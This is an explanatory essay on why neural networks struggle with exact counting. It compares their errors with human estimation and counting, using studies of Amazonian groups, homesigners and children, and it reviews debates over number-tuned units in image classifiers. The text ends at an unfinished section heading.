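# Why neural networks fail at exact counting, and what that says about generalization

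## Estimating, counting and how networks represent number

A person who glances at a picture of 40 dots can quickly estimate, without any schooling, that there are about 40. They can get the exact number by counting, which means pointing at each dot in turn while reciting the number words. Counting has to be learned and takes longer, but if done without mistakes it gives the exact number for a set of any size.

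Neural networks can solve very hard mathematical problems, but many still miscount the letters in a word, items in a list or objects in a picture once the number passes some limit. Their mistakes are a clue to how they arrive at an answer. It is natural to compare these mistakes with those people make, which psychologists have measured for decades.

### Estimates and their scatter

Numerosity is the number of items in a set, as a person or an animal perceives or represents it without symbols. People see the number of items immediately, without counting, when there are no more than about four, which psychologists call subitizing. *Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber’s law?* (Testolin and McClelland, 2020) revisits an experiment by Revkin and colleagues in which adults named 1 to 4 dots quickly and almost without error, but were slower and much less accurate with more dots.

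When people have no time to count larger sets, they estimate the quantity using the approximate number system, which humans share with many animal species. *Perceptual grouping, not covert attention, drives the connectedness effect in the ANS* reports a broad consensus that this system exists. There is less agreement about how it works. According to *Part–whole effects in visual number estimation*, some researchers suspect that the estimates come from other sensory cues rather than from number itself.

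If a person estimates the same set many times, the answers scatter around some average, and the scatter widens as the set grows. Weber's law gives the simplest form of this relation:

σ(n) = w × n

Here n is the true number, σ(n) is the standard deviation of the estimates, and w is the Weber fraction, which is roughly constant for a given person. If w is 0.15, the standard deviation for 10 items is 1.5, so about two thirds of the estimates fall between 8.5 and 11.5. For 100 items it is 15, and the same share falls between 85 and 115. The relative error is the same in both cases, but an exact answer is much less likely for 100 items. If the estimates follow a bell curve around the true number and the person rounds to the nearest whole number, about 26% of the answers are exactly right for 10 items and under 3% for 100. The law also implies that the difficulty of telling two sets apart depends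 on the ratio of their sizes, so telling 100 from 120 is as hard as telling 10 from 12.

The figure of 0.15 is a convention. Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2025), in *Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI*, used it for an idealized human observer to compare with AI models. But Guillaume and Van Rinsveld (2018), in *Comparing Numerical Comparison Tasks*, pooled more than 68 experimental studies and found values for young adults ranging from under 10% to more than 60%.

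The law does not hold strictly in people or animals either. In the data that Testolin and McClelland reanalysed, the ratio of spread to average estimate was 0.28 for 30 dots and only 0.11 for 80. Part of that drop is an artefact, because participants could answer only in multiples of ten from 10 to 80, which compressed the answers at both ends. But even after accounting for this limit, a constant ratio did not fit the whole range. Two rats that had to press a lever a set number of times deviated further from the law, with the spread of their presses growing more like the square root of the target. So a network whose spread is not exactly proportional to the number may still be doing something close to what people and animals do.

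### Counting as a procedure

In 1978 the psychologists Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel set out principles that a meaningful count obeys. *Can you help me count these pennies?* lists five:

- One-to-one: each item gets exactly one number word.
- Stable order: the words come in the same order every time.
- Cardinality: the last word gives the size of the set.
- Abstraction: the items can be things of any kind.
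- Order irrelevance: it does not matter which item comes first.

The one-to-one, stable-order and cardinality principles define the counting procedure, while abstraction and order irrelevance describe how widely it applies. A person counting starts at zero, then repeatedly marks an uncounted item and moves to the next number until no unmarked items remain. The last number reached is the answer. This requires keeping track of both the running total and which items have been counted. An error in tracking the items makes the answer one too low if an item is skipped or one too high if an item is counted twice, while an error in the total can change the answer by any amount.

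Sarnecka and Carey (2008), in *How Counting Represents Number*, explain why a procedure as short as counting works for sets of every size. If a number word stands for n items, the next word on the list stands for n + 1, so anyone who can take one step correctly can in principle take them all. Children need a long time to work this out. Counting does not require words. Gelman and Cordes (2001), in *Counting in Animals and Humans*, allow that a pulse generator or a computer can qualify as a counting device.

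People who count also make mistakes, but their mistakes grow differently. Suppose that each step carries the same small, independent chance of a skip or a double count. The spread of the totals then grows with the square root of the number:

σ(n) = k × √n

If a counter and an estimator both have a spread of 1.5 at 10 items, the counter's spread at 100 would be about 4.7 and the estimator's would be 15. Cordes, Gelman and colleagues, in *Variability Signatures Distinguish Verbal from Nonverbal Counting*, tested this by asking adults to press a key a given number of times as fast as they could. In one condition they said "the" at every press, which blocks silent counting; in two others they counted aloud. On logarithmic axes, the ratio of spread to number should be flat for estimators and fall with a slope of −0.5 for counters. The average slopes were −0.06 with "the", and −0.51 and −0.69 with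 counting aloud. The groups had at most eight people, and one of the two counting slopes fell just short of being significantly different from zero, but the results are close to what the two formulas predict.

Gelman and Cordes think that people who cannot use words still count in a sense. They compare the process to pouring one cup of liquid into a beaker for each item, in sequence, so that the final level represents the total. This process follows the principles that define counting, but its result is an estimate because the memory of the level is noisy, and the noise grows with the level. Exact counting, in a person or a machine, therefore requires both one correct step per item and a running total that stays exact however large it gets.

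### Networks, and where a count could sit in them

A neural network is a very large formula. Its input is a list of numbers that encodes a text or a picture. Many simple units each compute a weighted sum of the numbers they receive, apply a fixed function to it and pass the result on. Training sets the weights: a program feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired one, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this for an enormous number of examples. If a trained network counts, it does so because counting reduced the error on its training examples, not because someone wrote a counting rule into the weights.

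A language model is a network trained to predict the next token, the unit of text it reads, often a word or part of a word. Most current ones are transformers, which combine information from different tokens by attention. For each token, attention takes a weighted average over the tokens available to it, with weights that depend on their content and position. The average of identical items is the same for 5 as for 500, so a transformer needs some other mechanism to count them. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and carries an internal state forward, more like the person pointing at dots. In any network, the internal state is the set of numbers computed between input and output, and any running total has to be there.

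Researchers look for a count inside a network with a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from the network's internal state. In the simplest case, they record the state for many inputs whose true count they know, find the weighted sum of its numbers that comes closest to the count, and check that sum on inputs they held back. A successful probe proves that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, could read the count from the internal states of six models at every depth they probed, but when they altered that quantity at the end of the prompt, the models' answers hardly ever changed.

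A model can also keep a running total in its chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before the answer. These steps work as memory because the model reads them as it continues writing. However, Dai and Fan point out that if a model makes a note halfway along a row of identical items, it cannot match the note to the item it had reached, because nothing distinguishes that item from its neighbours.

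### Why counting makes a good test

The training distribution is the range of examples a network learned from and how often each kind occurred. A network can do well on similar examples because it learned the rule or because it learned a shortcut that works only within that range. Researchers test outside the range to tell which it learned. Length generalization is correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training, such as counting 60 items after training on sets of up to 50. Systematic generalization is broader and means applying a learned rule to new combinations or sizes of familiar parts. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) re-examined a network that an earlier paper had reported as perfectly systematic, and found that even slight changes to the distribution of its training data could make it blatantly unsystematic.

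Counting suits this kind of testing unusually well. The rule fits in a sentence and requires no knowledge of the world. It applies to inputs of any length, so a tester can always produce a longer case than any the model has seen, and the right answer is never in dispute. According to *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024), learning to count means learning to count without limit, whether one starts from the axioms that define the natural numbers or from the way children learn.

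Telling a model the rule does not ensure that it can apply the rule to long inputs. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, could tell if all the numbers in a sequence were positive. One version of the prompt spelled out the method: assume yes, scan from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample. This helped on short and moderate sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as they grew longer. The task resembles counting in that one short rule works for sequences of any length.

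A weakness of the test is that a model can count items accurately only if it can tell them apart. A model that cannot distinguish overlapping objects in a photograph, or that receives several letters as a single token, may fail for reasons that have little to do with number.

### Three patterns of error

A model's counting errors usually have some structure. They may scatter more widely as the number grows, which is characteristic of estimation. Testolin and colleagues check for this by tabulating how often a model gives each answer to each true number, then correlating the table with that of their ideal observer, which is perfect up to four and follows Weber's law above that. A related sign is accuracy that depends on the ratio between two numbers. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) had a network pick the larger of two three-digit numerals; it was right 97% of the time when one was half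 the other and 68% when they differed by a fifteenth. That network read written digits and never saw sets of objects, so a human-like error curve alone is not evidence of human-like perception.

Another pattern is a sudden collapse, in which answers stay exact up to some length and then nearly all go wrong. Accuracy falls with length under almost any account, so the useful measure is how abruptly it falls. Suppose a counter has a 1% chance at each item of a slip that makes the final count wrong. Its share of exact answers falls to 80% at 22 items, 50% at 69 and 20% at 160. The drop from 80% to 20% therefore spans twice the length at which accuracy is 50%, and this ratio holds for any small slip rate. For an estimator that obeys Weber's law, the drop spans 2.1 times that length. Dai and Fan had language models count rows of identical items and found that the drop typically spanned about a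 tenth of the length at which exact answers stopped being the majority. That is about twenty times too abrupt for accumulating slips or ordinary estimation, which suggests that some limited resource runs out, though the curve alone cannot show which. The point of collapse also varies a great deal between models. For pictures of dots, *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reported that one model gave reliable exact answers up to 3, several others up to 6 or 7, and the two strongest up to around 60 or more.

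Another error pattern is giving the same few numbers whatever the input. Testolin and colleagues found that ViLT and BLIP-2, two older models that answer questions about images, repeatedly gave stock answers such as 4 or 6. A plausible source is the training data. The same researchers found that in two large collections of captioned images, small numbers are far more common than large ones, and round numbers such as 20 and 30 are more common than their size would suggest. A model with no usable count may return a frequent number instead. The patterns can also occur together. In Dai and Fan's tests, many of the wrong answers past the point of collapse were round numbers.

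### Two ways of scoring the same answers

Exact-match accuracy is the share of answers that equal the true count. Mean error is how far off the answers are on average, and it can rank two models in the opposite order. Suppose each model sees five pictures of 20 objects. One answers 20, 20, 20, 20 and 70, which is 80% exact with a mean error of 10. The other answers 19, 21, 19, 21 and 20, which is 20% exact with a mean error of 0.8.

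Real models can also rank differently by exact accuracy and by average error. Testolin and colleagues found that on pictures of up to ten objects, GPT-4V was exactly right 74% of the time and Gemini Pro 60%, though both models are now several generations old. They also divided each error by the true number before averaging, so being off by 2 counts more for 4 objects than for 10. By this measure Gemini Pro did better, with an average error of 0.10 against 0.13 for GPT-4V. Since exact answers add no error, these averages imply that GPT-4V's wrong answers were off by about 50% of the true number on average, and Gemini Pro's by about 25%.

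Exact-match accuracy is better than normalized error for deciding whether a model counts. An estimator with a Weber fraction of 0.15 has a normalized error of about 0.12 at both 10 and 100 items, even though almost none of its answers are exact at 100. But exact-match accuracy treats 99 and 12 as equally wrong when the correct count is 100, so distinguishing an estimator from a guesser requires examining the wrong answers.

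## People without words for large numbers, and children learning to count

Some languages have very few number words, and many of their speakers grow up without learning to count. When these adults work with a set of eight objects, they show how far people can get by estimating and using common sense. Children elsewhere learn to count, but most take more than a year to work out what the number words they recite mean, and they learn the meanings in a fixed order.

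### Two studies of the Pirahã

The Pirahã are hunter-gatherers on the Maici River in the Brazilian Amazon. In *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004), Peter Gordon tested seven Pirahã adults, though four men supplied most of the data. In the simplest task, he laid out a row of up to ten batteries and asked the participant to make a matching row. In harder versions, he turned his row by 90 degrees or showed the objects for only one second. In another task, he put nuts in a can and took them out one at a time, and the participant had to say after each removal whether any were left.

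Participants were mostly right with up to two or three objects. Above that, accuracy stayed around 75% in the simplest task, but in some harder tasks it fell to zero for the largest sets. The answers still centred on the true number, and above three their spread was about 15% of the number, which is typical of college students when they estimate. Gordon concluded that people whose language has no counting words cannot represent exact quantities even as small as four or five. This is a strong version of the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf's hypothesis that language determines what people can think.

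The errors in the simplest task were the most surprising, because matching one row to another requires only pairing the items, not counting them. The participants may have had no notion of exact quantity, or they may have just misunderstood the task. *The relationship between culture and cognition / language*, a page by the MIT laboratory that later repeated the experiment, describes a video in which someone tells a participant that the experimenter wants the task done faster, which was not what Gordon wanted.

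Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, repeated the tasks with 14 adults. One researcher spoke Pirahã, and the team first demonstrated most of the tasks with two and three objects. The experimenter put out spools of thread, and the participant responded with a line of balloons.

| Task | What the experimenter did | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Laid the spools in an even row | 54 of 56 |
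| Uneven | Grouped the spools irregularly within the row | 50 of 56 |
| Orthogonal | Laid the row pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
| Hidden | Laid out a row, then covered it | 24 of 56 |
| Nuts in a can | Dropped the spools one by one into an opaque cup | 12 of 36 |

The first two tasks have a simple solution: put one balloon next to each spool. A participant who does this doesn't need to know how many spools there are, but does need to understand that one balloon too many or too few would be wrong. Covering the spools makes this method impossible, so the participant has to remember the quantity instead. Turning the row lowered accuracy just as much, even though every spool stayed in view, so participants needed to be able to pair the objects directly as well as see them. In the three harder tasks, the ratio of spread to number was between 0.15 and 0.21, as in Gordon's data.

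This changed how researchers read the first study. Frank and colleagues argue that number words are a tool for keeping track of exact quantities across time and place, and do not create the idea of an exact quantity. They suspect that Gordon's batteries rolled around on an uneven surface, which would also explain why his participants made more errors with longer rows. They do not claim that the Pirahã have a mental representation of, say, exactly eight, because the pairing method does not require one.

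They also asked speakers to describe the number of spools as it grew from one to ten or shrank from ten to one. Speakers used the word Gordon had translated as "roughly one" only for a single spool when the set was growing, but for up to six when it was shrinking. The word therefore seems to mean something like "few", which would leave Pirahã with no word for any exact number.

However, the near-perfect score on one-to-one matching is in doubt. When another team repeated the task, its Pirahã participants could not consistently match more than three objects, even though they had nothing to remember.

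### Number words without counting

The Mundurukú, who also live in the Brazilian Amazon, have words for one to five. Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004), in *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, compared 55 speakers with ten French adults. Asked to point to the larger of two sets of 20 to 80 dots, even the youngest group, with an average age under five, was right 70.5% of the time. The Weber fraction was 0.17 for the Mundurukú and 0.12 for the French. The Mundurukú were as precise as the French at judging whether two sets of dots they had watched disappear into a can totalled more than a third set.

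The results for exact subtraction were very different. Participants saw up to eight dots go into the can and some come out, then had to say whether 0, 1 or 2 remained. The Mundurukú were close to perfect when the starting number was below four, but were right only 49.6% of the time when it was eight (guessing would give 33.3%). Estimation accounts for this decline. With a Weber fraction of 0.17, estimates of eight and seven have standard deviations of about 1.4 and 1.2. If the errors are independent, the estimated difference has a standard deviation of about 1.8, but the possible answers are only 1 apart.

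The Mundurukú did not use their own number words exactly either. They used their word for five, which can be translated as "a handful", for anything from five to nine dots, and they used it for only 28% of the sets of five. Pica and colleagues conclude that having names for numbers may not be enough, and that the Mundurukú lack a counting routine. Some could match dots to their fingers and toes if asked, but they did it slowly and rarely.

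Unlike people in industrial societies, both groups have little use for exact large numbers in daily life, and this could explain the results just as well as language does. Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Number without a language model* (2011) by testing four deaf adults in Nicaragua. They could not hear Spanish and had never had access to a sign language, so they communicated with their families in gestures of their own, called homesigns. All four had paid jobs and could tell which of two banknotes was worth more.

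These homesigners matched sets of up to three objects correctly 93% of the time. For larger sets, they were correct 33% of the time, compared with 91% for hearing Nicaraguans who had not gone to school and 94% for deaf users of American Sign Language. The homesigners' answers were approximately right, as the Pirahã's were. When one homesigner retold a story about ten sheep, he held up nine fingers.

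Another experiment tested whether the homesigners knew that a set has an exact size. The experimenter put between 3 and 20 objects in a box and showed the number with her fingers. She then stirred the objects, took one out, doubled them or left them alone, and asked how many there were. When the number had not changed, the homesigners repeated her gesture 97% of the time. When it had changed, they never repeated her gesture, and they adjusted it in the right direction in 92.5% of cases. So they understood that removing even one object makes the old number wrong, but had no reliable way to find the new one.

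They did sometimes use their fingers to stand for objects they could see, but not for objects they felt one after another, where it would have helped most. Living in a society that uses exact numbers was clearly not enough for these four people. The study cannot show whether number words in particular would have been enough, because homesigners lack a conventional language altogether.

### How high a person can count

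The Tsimane' of Bolivia allow a comparison within a single culture, because their language can express large numbers in base ten but adults vary in how far they can count. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, gave 30 adults a matching task and estimated the set size at which each person switched from exact to approximate answers. Each person's highest verbal count limited this switch point. According to da Silva Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language with exactly twenty number words*, the people who could count to only about 20 matched simple arrangements fairly well, and the limit appeared as the tasks became more complex.

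Pitt and colleagues call this unambiguous evidence that language makes large exact number concepts possible. The evidence is stronger than a comparison between the Pirahã and the French, because everyone in the study shares a language and a way of life. But the study did not randomly assign people to learn more number words, and those who had more schooling or handled money more often might both count higher and match better. Still, general skill alone would not explain why the switch should come no later than the last number word a person knows, so where the switch occurs is better evidence than the correlation.

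### The Give-N task

Researchers use the Give-N task to test whether a child understands number words. The experimenter puts a pile of objects, such as ten toy fish, in front of the child and asks for a certain number of them, then repeats the request with other numbers. Under the criteria described in *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations* (Carey and Barner, 2019), a child is a "two-knower" if they give two fish in at least two out of three requests for two and do not also give two when asked for other numbers.

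A separate test asks the child to count aloud as high as possible. In work with Tsimane' children, *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data* used 12 pebbles for Give-N and recorded the higher of each child's counts in Spanish and Tsimane'. The two tests measure different abilities, and the psychologist Karen Wynn showed in the early 1990s how far apart they can be. Children from middle-class families in the United States can recite the numbers to about ten soon after they turn two, but at first do not know what any of the words mean. They then go through these stages:

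- They learn what "one" means. If asked for any other number, they typically grab a handful.
- Some months later they learn "two", then "three" and sometimes "four", always in that order.
- At about three and a half to four, they can suddenly give any number that they can count to. Psychologists say that such a child knows the cardinal principle.

According to Hyde's (2017) summary of Wynn's result, children who have not reached this last stage can tell larger sets apart only approximately and cannot produce a requested number of objects. Children outside the United States also show this gap between reciting numbers and understanding them. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* found that children in an Amazonian group could almost always count aloud to higher numbers than they could give in objects when asked.

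Mathieu Le Corre and Susan Carey asked whether children who have not reached the last stage know roughly what the larger number words mean. If they did, they should usually say a larger number for eight dots than for five, even when the dots appear too briefly to count. Carey and Barner report that three-knowers and four-knowers name sets of up to four accurately but give random answers for larger ones. About half of the children who have only recently grasped the cardinal principle also answer randomly for larger sets, even though they can hand over exactly eight fish by counting.

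Even children at the last stage may not fully understand number. A child could count out fish until reaching the requested word without knowing why this works. In a series of five experiments, US children aged 3 to 5 did a set-matching task adapted from the Amazonian studies. Children who knew the cardinal principle were better at exact matching than those who knew only a few number words, but still made mistakes.

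### Where exact number comes from

Gelman and Gallistel, who formulated the five counting principles, thought that children are born knowing them implicitly and only have to learn which words the local language uses for counting. The homesigners' grasp of exact size fits this view, since nobody could have explained it to them in words. The long delay between learning to recite the number words and learning to give the right number of objects is harder to reconcile with it, because a child who knows what counting is for and can recite to ten should be able to give five fish.

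Defenders reply that Give-N also requires the child to remember the request, keep count and stop at the right moment. That may explain some failures with large sets. But handing over three fish is hardly more demanding than handing over two, and children can do the latter months before they can do the former.

Other researchers think number words get their meaning from the approximate number system. A child who often hears "seven" near sets of about seven would link the word to that estimate, much as people link "loud" to a range of volumes. Adults connect number words with estimates, and people who can tell set sizes apart more precisely tend to be slightly better at arithmetic. But Carey and Barner argue that children form this connection too late for it to explain how they learn to count, and the random answers above four suggest the same.

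In one experiment, 60 children who had recently grasped the cardinal principle were taught to pick which of two pictures showed "ten" animals, for example when the other showed 20. They then had to choose between pictures of new animals in new positions. Although children of that age can easily tell 10 from 20, they chose correctly only 52% of the time, and did no better when the other picture had 30. If they had expected every number word to name an estimated quantity, the training should have been enough for them to recognize "ten" in the new pictures.

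Carey and Barner also object in principle. An estimate is a point on a continuous scale, like a length. No length comes immediately after another, so nothing on the scale corresponds to adding exactly one. The scale also can't show that two sets are equal by pairing each item in one with an item in the other, with none left over. Estimates may still play a part in learning to count, but they would have to be combined with something that supplies both ideas.

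Carey's own account, called bootstrapping, starts from small sets instead. Infants can keep track of up to three objects by holding a separate mental symbol for each, which psychologists call parallel individuation. Children learn "one", "two" and "three" by linking each word to sets of that size. Meanwhile, they memorize the count list as a meaningless routine. At some point they notice that moving from "one" to "two", or from "two" to "three", goes with adding one object. They generalize this to the whole list and infer that the word after "seven" means one more than seven. This account explains why children learn the first few number words one at a time and the rest all at once.

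In 2006 Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield objected that this generalization assumes what it should explain. They pointed out that what a child knows about one, two and three also fits a number system that runs in a circle, like the hours on a clock. In such a system, moving to the next number still means adding one, but the same number is eventually reused for a much larger set. To rule this out, the child would already have to know that the numbers never return to the start, which is part of what bootstrapping was supposed to teach them.

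Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence answered that the same objection would rule out all learning by generalizing from examples, because any finite set of examples fits countless rules. Carey and Barner also make the step smaller than in the original account. In their account, children first learn counting as a procedure and only gradually discover that it implements two logical ideas: every number has a successor, and two sets are equal in size if their members can be paired off.

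Some evidence suggests that children learn later, and partly from language, that numbers never end. Many children in the United States say so by about five and a half. In one study, four- and five-year-olds who had worked out how their language builds new number words were more likely to believe it, although this skill was not directly linked to knowing that every number has a successor.

The reply seems right that bootstrapping is no worse off than other kinds of learning. But it does not explain why children settle on the endless sequence rather than the circular one, when both fit what they have seen. If they prefer it because it is simpler, they already have that preference when they start learning to count. The disagreement with Gelman and Gallistel is then partly about whether people are born with principles of counting or with a more general tendency to favour some rules over others.

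### One visual system or two

Bootstrapping assumes that people use one system to recognize small sets and another to estimate large ones. The sharp change at about four objects seems to support this. But *Limited Information-Processing Capacity in Vision Explains Number Psychophysics* (Cheyette, Wu and Piantadosi, 2024) argues that a single system with limited capacity would produce the same change.

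Two of them had earlier proposed that people represent small numbers more precisely because they need them more often. The frequency with which people encounter a number n is roughly proportional to 1/n², so seven comes up about 1/49 as often as one. The newer model starts from memory for where objects are. It imagines a viewer who wants to remember which positions in a scene hold an object, but can take in only a limited amount of information. The best such a viewer can do is to remember scene s as scene s′ with probability

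Q(s′ | s) ∝ P(s′) × exp(−P(s) × L(s, s′) / λ)

Here P is how common a scene is, L is the penalty for objects missed or wrongly added, and λ is set to keep the viewer within the information limit. Adding up Q over all scenes with k objects gives the probability that the viewer sees k.

The information needed to represent a few objects fits within the limit, so nearly all the probability goes to the true scene and the number is exact. More objects require more information, partly because they can be arranged in more ways. On the experiments' 7 × 7 grid, two objects can be placed in 1,176 ways, four in 211,876 and eight in about 451 million. Above the limit, the probability spreads over similar scenes, many of which have slightly more or fewer objects, so the estimates scatter roughly as Weber's law predicts.

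Cheyette and colleagues tested this by having people spot which object had changed position and, separately, estimate how many objects there were. In an experiment where 100 people did both tasks, those who were better at the first were also better at the second, and the capacity inferred from each was about the same. The model also predicts that people who get only a very short glimpse should make mistakes even with three or four objects, which would be hard to explain if people had a fixed number of mental slots.

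If the model is right, the change at four is not evidence for two systems, and both subitizing and Weber's law come from general limits on vision. This would weaken one of the arguments for bootstrapping, but not the main idea, because children could still start from the sets they happen to see exactly. The model does not cover counting itself, which lets a person get past these limits by dealing with one object at a time.

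### What exact counting requires

To count, a person needs to understand that a set has an exact size, which changes if a single object is added or removed. The experiment with the box shows that people can understand this without a conventional language. It is still unclear whether this understanding is innate. The homesigners were adults who had used money for years, and the conflicting results on one-to-one matching do not establish how far the Pirahã share it.

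Counting also requires markers in a fixed order, at least as many as there are objects. Number words are the most common kind. Medical Xpress (2022) quotes Edward Gibson, one of the researchers in the Tsimane' study, as saying that fingers could serve instead, as long as they represent the numbers independently. Carey and Barner point out that many societies tallied on the body before they named the numbers. In some dialects of Hup, an Amazonian language, the word for five means "one-hand".

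The strongest evidence that the markers need not be words comes from Australian children who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, which have no words for large exact numbers. These children did as well on exact number tasks as English-speaking children in Melbourne. According to *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition*, they used spatial strategies where the Melbourne children relied on words. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of the Tsimane' results, that people can represent exact numbers only as far as their number words go. Remembering how objects were arranged may preserve their number without counting, but only when there is a layout to remember.

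Exact counting requires a routine for using number words, as well as the words themselves. The Mundurukú have number words up to five but no such routine, and their words remain approximate. Two-year-olds can recite the list of number words but do not yet know that it is used to find how many things there are. Researchers broadly agree that counting requires this knowledge, but disagree about whether children discover it or are born with it.

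Even the idea that everyone sees sets of up to three exactly, without help from language, is now disputed. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* (2025) found that deaf and hard-of-hearing children with late access to language were worse at representing small sets.

To count without limit, a person also needs a way to make new markers when the familiar ones run out. The Awetý of Brazil have expressions for one to twenty that refer to the fingers, hands, toes and feet. The one for twenty means "our feet are complete". Da Silva Sinha and colleagues tested 12 Awetý speakers on five matching tasks with up to 20 items. Their average accuracy was between 87.5% and 96.7%, not reliably different from that of 12 Portuguese speakers. In two of the tasks, the Awetý speakers heard a series of knocks and then laid out that many blocks, so they had to match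 a number they heard with objects they saw. They were still right about 90% of the time. All 12 said it is impossible to count past 20 in Awetý. The researchers did not test larger sets, so it is unknown whether the speakers would switch to estimating at 21, as the Tsimane' results suggest, or find some way to continue.

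## Image classifiers with units that respond to number

Newborn babies and many animals can tell a large set of objects from a much smaller one without being taught. One explanation is that a rough sense of number is a by-product of vision. This is hard to test on animals because researchers can't control everything an animal has seen. But they can choose every picture a neural network learns from, and they can also examine the network before training.

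### A network that learned to reproduce pictures

In 2012 Ivilin Stoianov and Marco Zorzi trained a network only to reconstruct pictures of sets of objects, without telling it how many objects there were. According to *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, they used 51,200 black-and-white pictures with up to 32 objects each. As the number of objects grew, the activity of some units in the network's deepest layer steadily rose or fell. Researchers call these summation units.

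*An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* (Zorzi and Testolin, 2017) describes how such a network estimates the number of objects in a picture. Early units act as filters, each detecting fine detail in one place. More objects activate more filters, but so do bigger objects, so the network corrects the filters' summed activity with a signal for the total area covered. After an output layer learned from examples to compare quantities, the model did so about as accurately as human adults, and its errors followed Weber's law.

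However, the training pictures all showed sets of objects, and the test pictures were of the same kind. A network trained on ordinary photographs for an unrelated purpose would be more convincing evidence.

### Tuned units in an object classifier

In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) reported units that respond to number in a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in a picture and combines the results over larger and larger areas. They trained the network on about 1.2 million photographs to assign the most prominent object in each to one of 1,000 categories, and it was right for 49.9% of new photographs. They then removed the layers that choose the category and showed the rest of the network 336 pictures, each showing 1 to 30 dots.

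A unit that seems to respond to number may instead respond to something that varies with it, such as the total area of the dots. The researchers therefore used three kinds of picture: one with dots of about the same size, one with the same total area and density for every number, and one with varied shapes inside an outline of constant size. For each unit, they ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether average responses differ between conditions by more than chance would explain. A unit passed if its response differed significantly between numbers (at the 1% level), but did not differ significantly between kinds of picture, and if the effect of number did not depend significantly on the kind of picture. Of the 37,632 units in the last layer, 3,601 (9.6%) passed.

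Each of these units had a preferred number, and its response weakened as the number of dots moved away from it. The average response curves fell more steeply below the preferred number than above it. On a logarithmic scale, they were symmetrical and about equally wide, so a unit preferring 20 responded to a range of numbers about ten times as wide as a unit preferring 2, in line with Weber's law. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys have similar curves, and more of the units and neurons prefer small numbers than large ones.

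Nasr and colleagues then trained a small extra network to judge from these units alone whether two pictures had the same number of dots. It was right for 81% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and made more mistakes when the numbers were close together. They concluded that a number sense can arise from mechanisms already present in the visual system. They did not claim that the network counted, and noted that true counting goes through items in sequence.

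### The dispute over sample size

In 2020, Zhang and Wu rejected this conclusion in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*. Nasr and colleagues had classified tens of thousands of units using only seven pictures for each combination of number and kind of picture. When Zhang and Wu repeated the test, only about 2% of units passed with 20 pictures per combination, and none passed with 80.

The original figure of 3,601 units is far more than chance alone would produce. If no unit responded to number, about 1% of them, or roughly 376, would still pass a test at the 1% level, however many pictures the researchers used. The drop to zero therefore probably comes from the other part of the test, which disqualifies units that respond to dot size or arrangement. With more pictures, the analysis detects weaker effects of this kind and disqualifies more units. On this reading, many units did respond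 to number, but all of them were also affected by the size or arrangement of the dots.

Some units can pass this strict test even with many pictures. Zhang and Wu also trained a network of the same design to name the number of dots, and about 60% of its units still passed with 100 pictures per combination. This network was right 95.6% of the time on new pictures like those in its training. When Zhang and Wu made the dots vary 50% more in size, its accuracy fell to 64.2%, and none of its units passed with 100 pictures per combination. So even training on number did not produce a response that was independent of size.

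The network was most accurate for small numbers. With the more variable dots, it was right 95.3% of the time for one dot, 91% for two and 88.3% for four, but only 36.3% for 30. In the network trained on photographs, the few units that preferred one, two or four also kept clear peaks in a larger test. Zhang and Wu compare this with subitizing, but ordinary estimation could produce the same advantage, because the network had to choose from 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30, and the ratios between neighboring options are much larger for small numbers. An estimator with a Weber fraction of 0.15 that picked the nearest option would be right about 95% of the time for two, 90% for four and 60% for eight, compared with the network's 72% for eight.

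### Networks with random weights

Zhang and Wu also ran the original test, with seven pictures per combination, on an untrained network with random weights. This time 12.8% of units passed, and their response curves looked like those of monkey neurons. Zhang and Wu took this as proof that the test was unsound.

In the same year, Gwangsu Kim, Se-Bum Paik and colleagues presented much the same observation as a discovery. *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, still had number-tuned units after the team randomly shuffled the weights of its filters. According to KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021), these units let the network compare numbers of dots even when total area or dot size was misleading.

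The team traced the tuning to units in earlier layers whose activity only rises or only falls as the number of dots increases. Suppose one unit's activity rises until there are ten dots and then levels off, while another's stays level until ten and then falls. A unit that adds the two will respond most strongly to ten. With enough random connections, some units will receive this combination by chance.

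If shuffled weights are enough to produce the tuned units, learning to recognize objects is not what creates them, contrary to what the 2019 study had suggested. An untrained network can plausibly have such units because random weights leave its design intact. A convolutional network applies each filter across the whole picture, so its total activity changes with the number of dots whatever the filters are. Zorzi and Testolin had already found that a network with fixed contrast filters and otherwise random weights could compare quantities well, and that experience with pictures of sets made it more precise.

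Finding tuned units in a network does not establish that the network uses them. Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, tested whether their network used the units that responded most strongly to pictures with no dots. Removing those units specifically impaired judgements of zero, so at least those judgements depended on them.

### Number in the pattern across units

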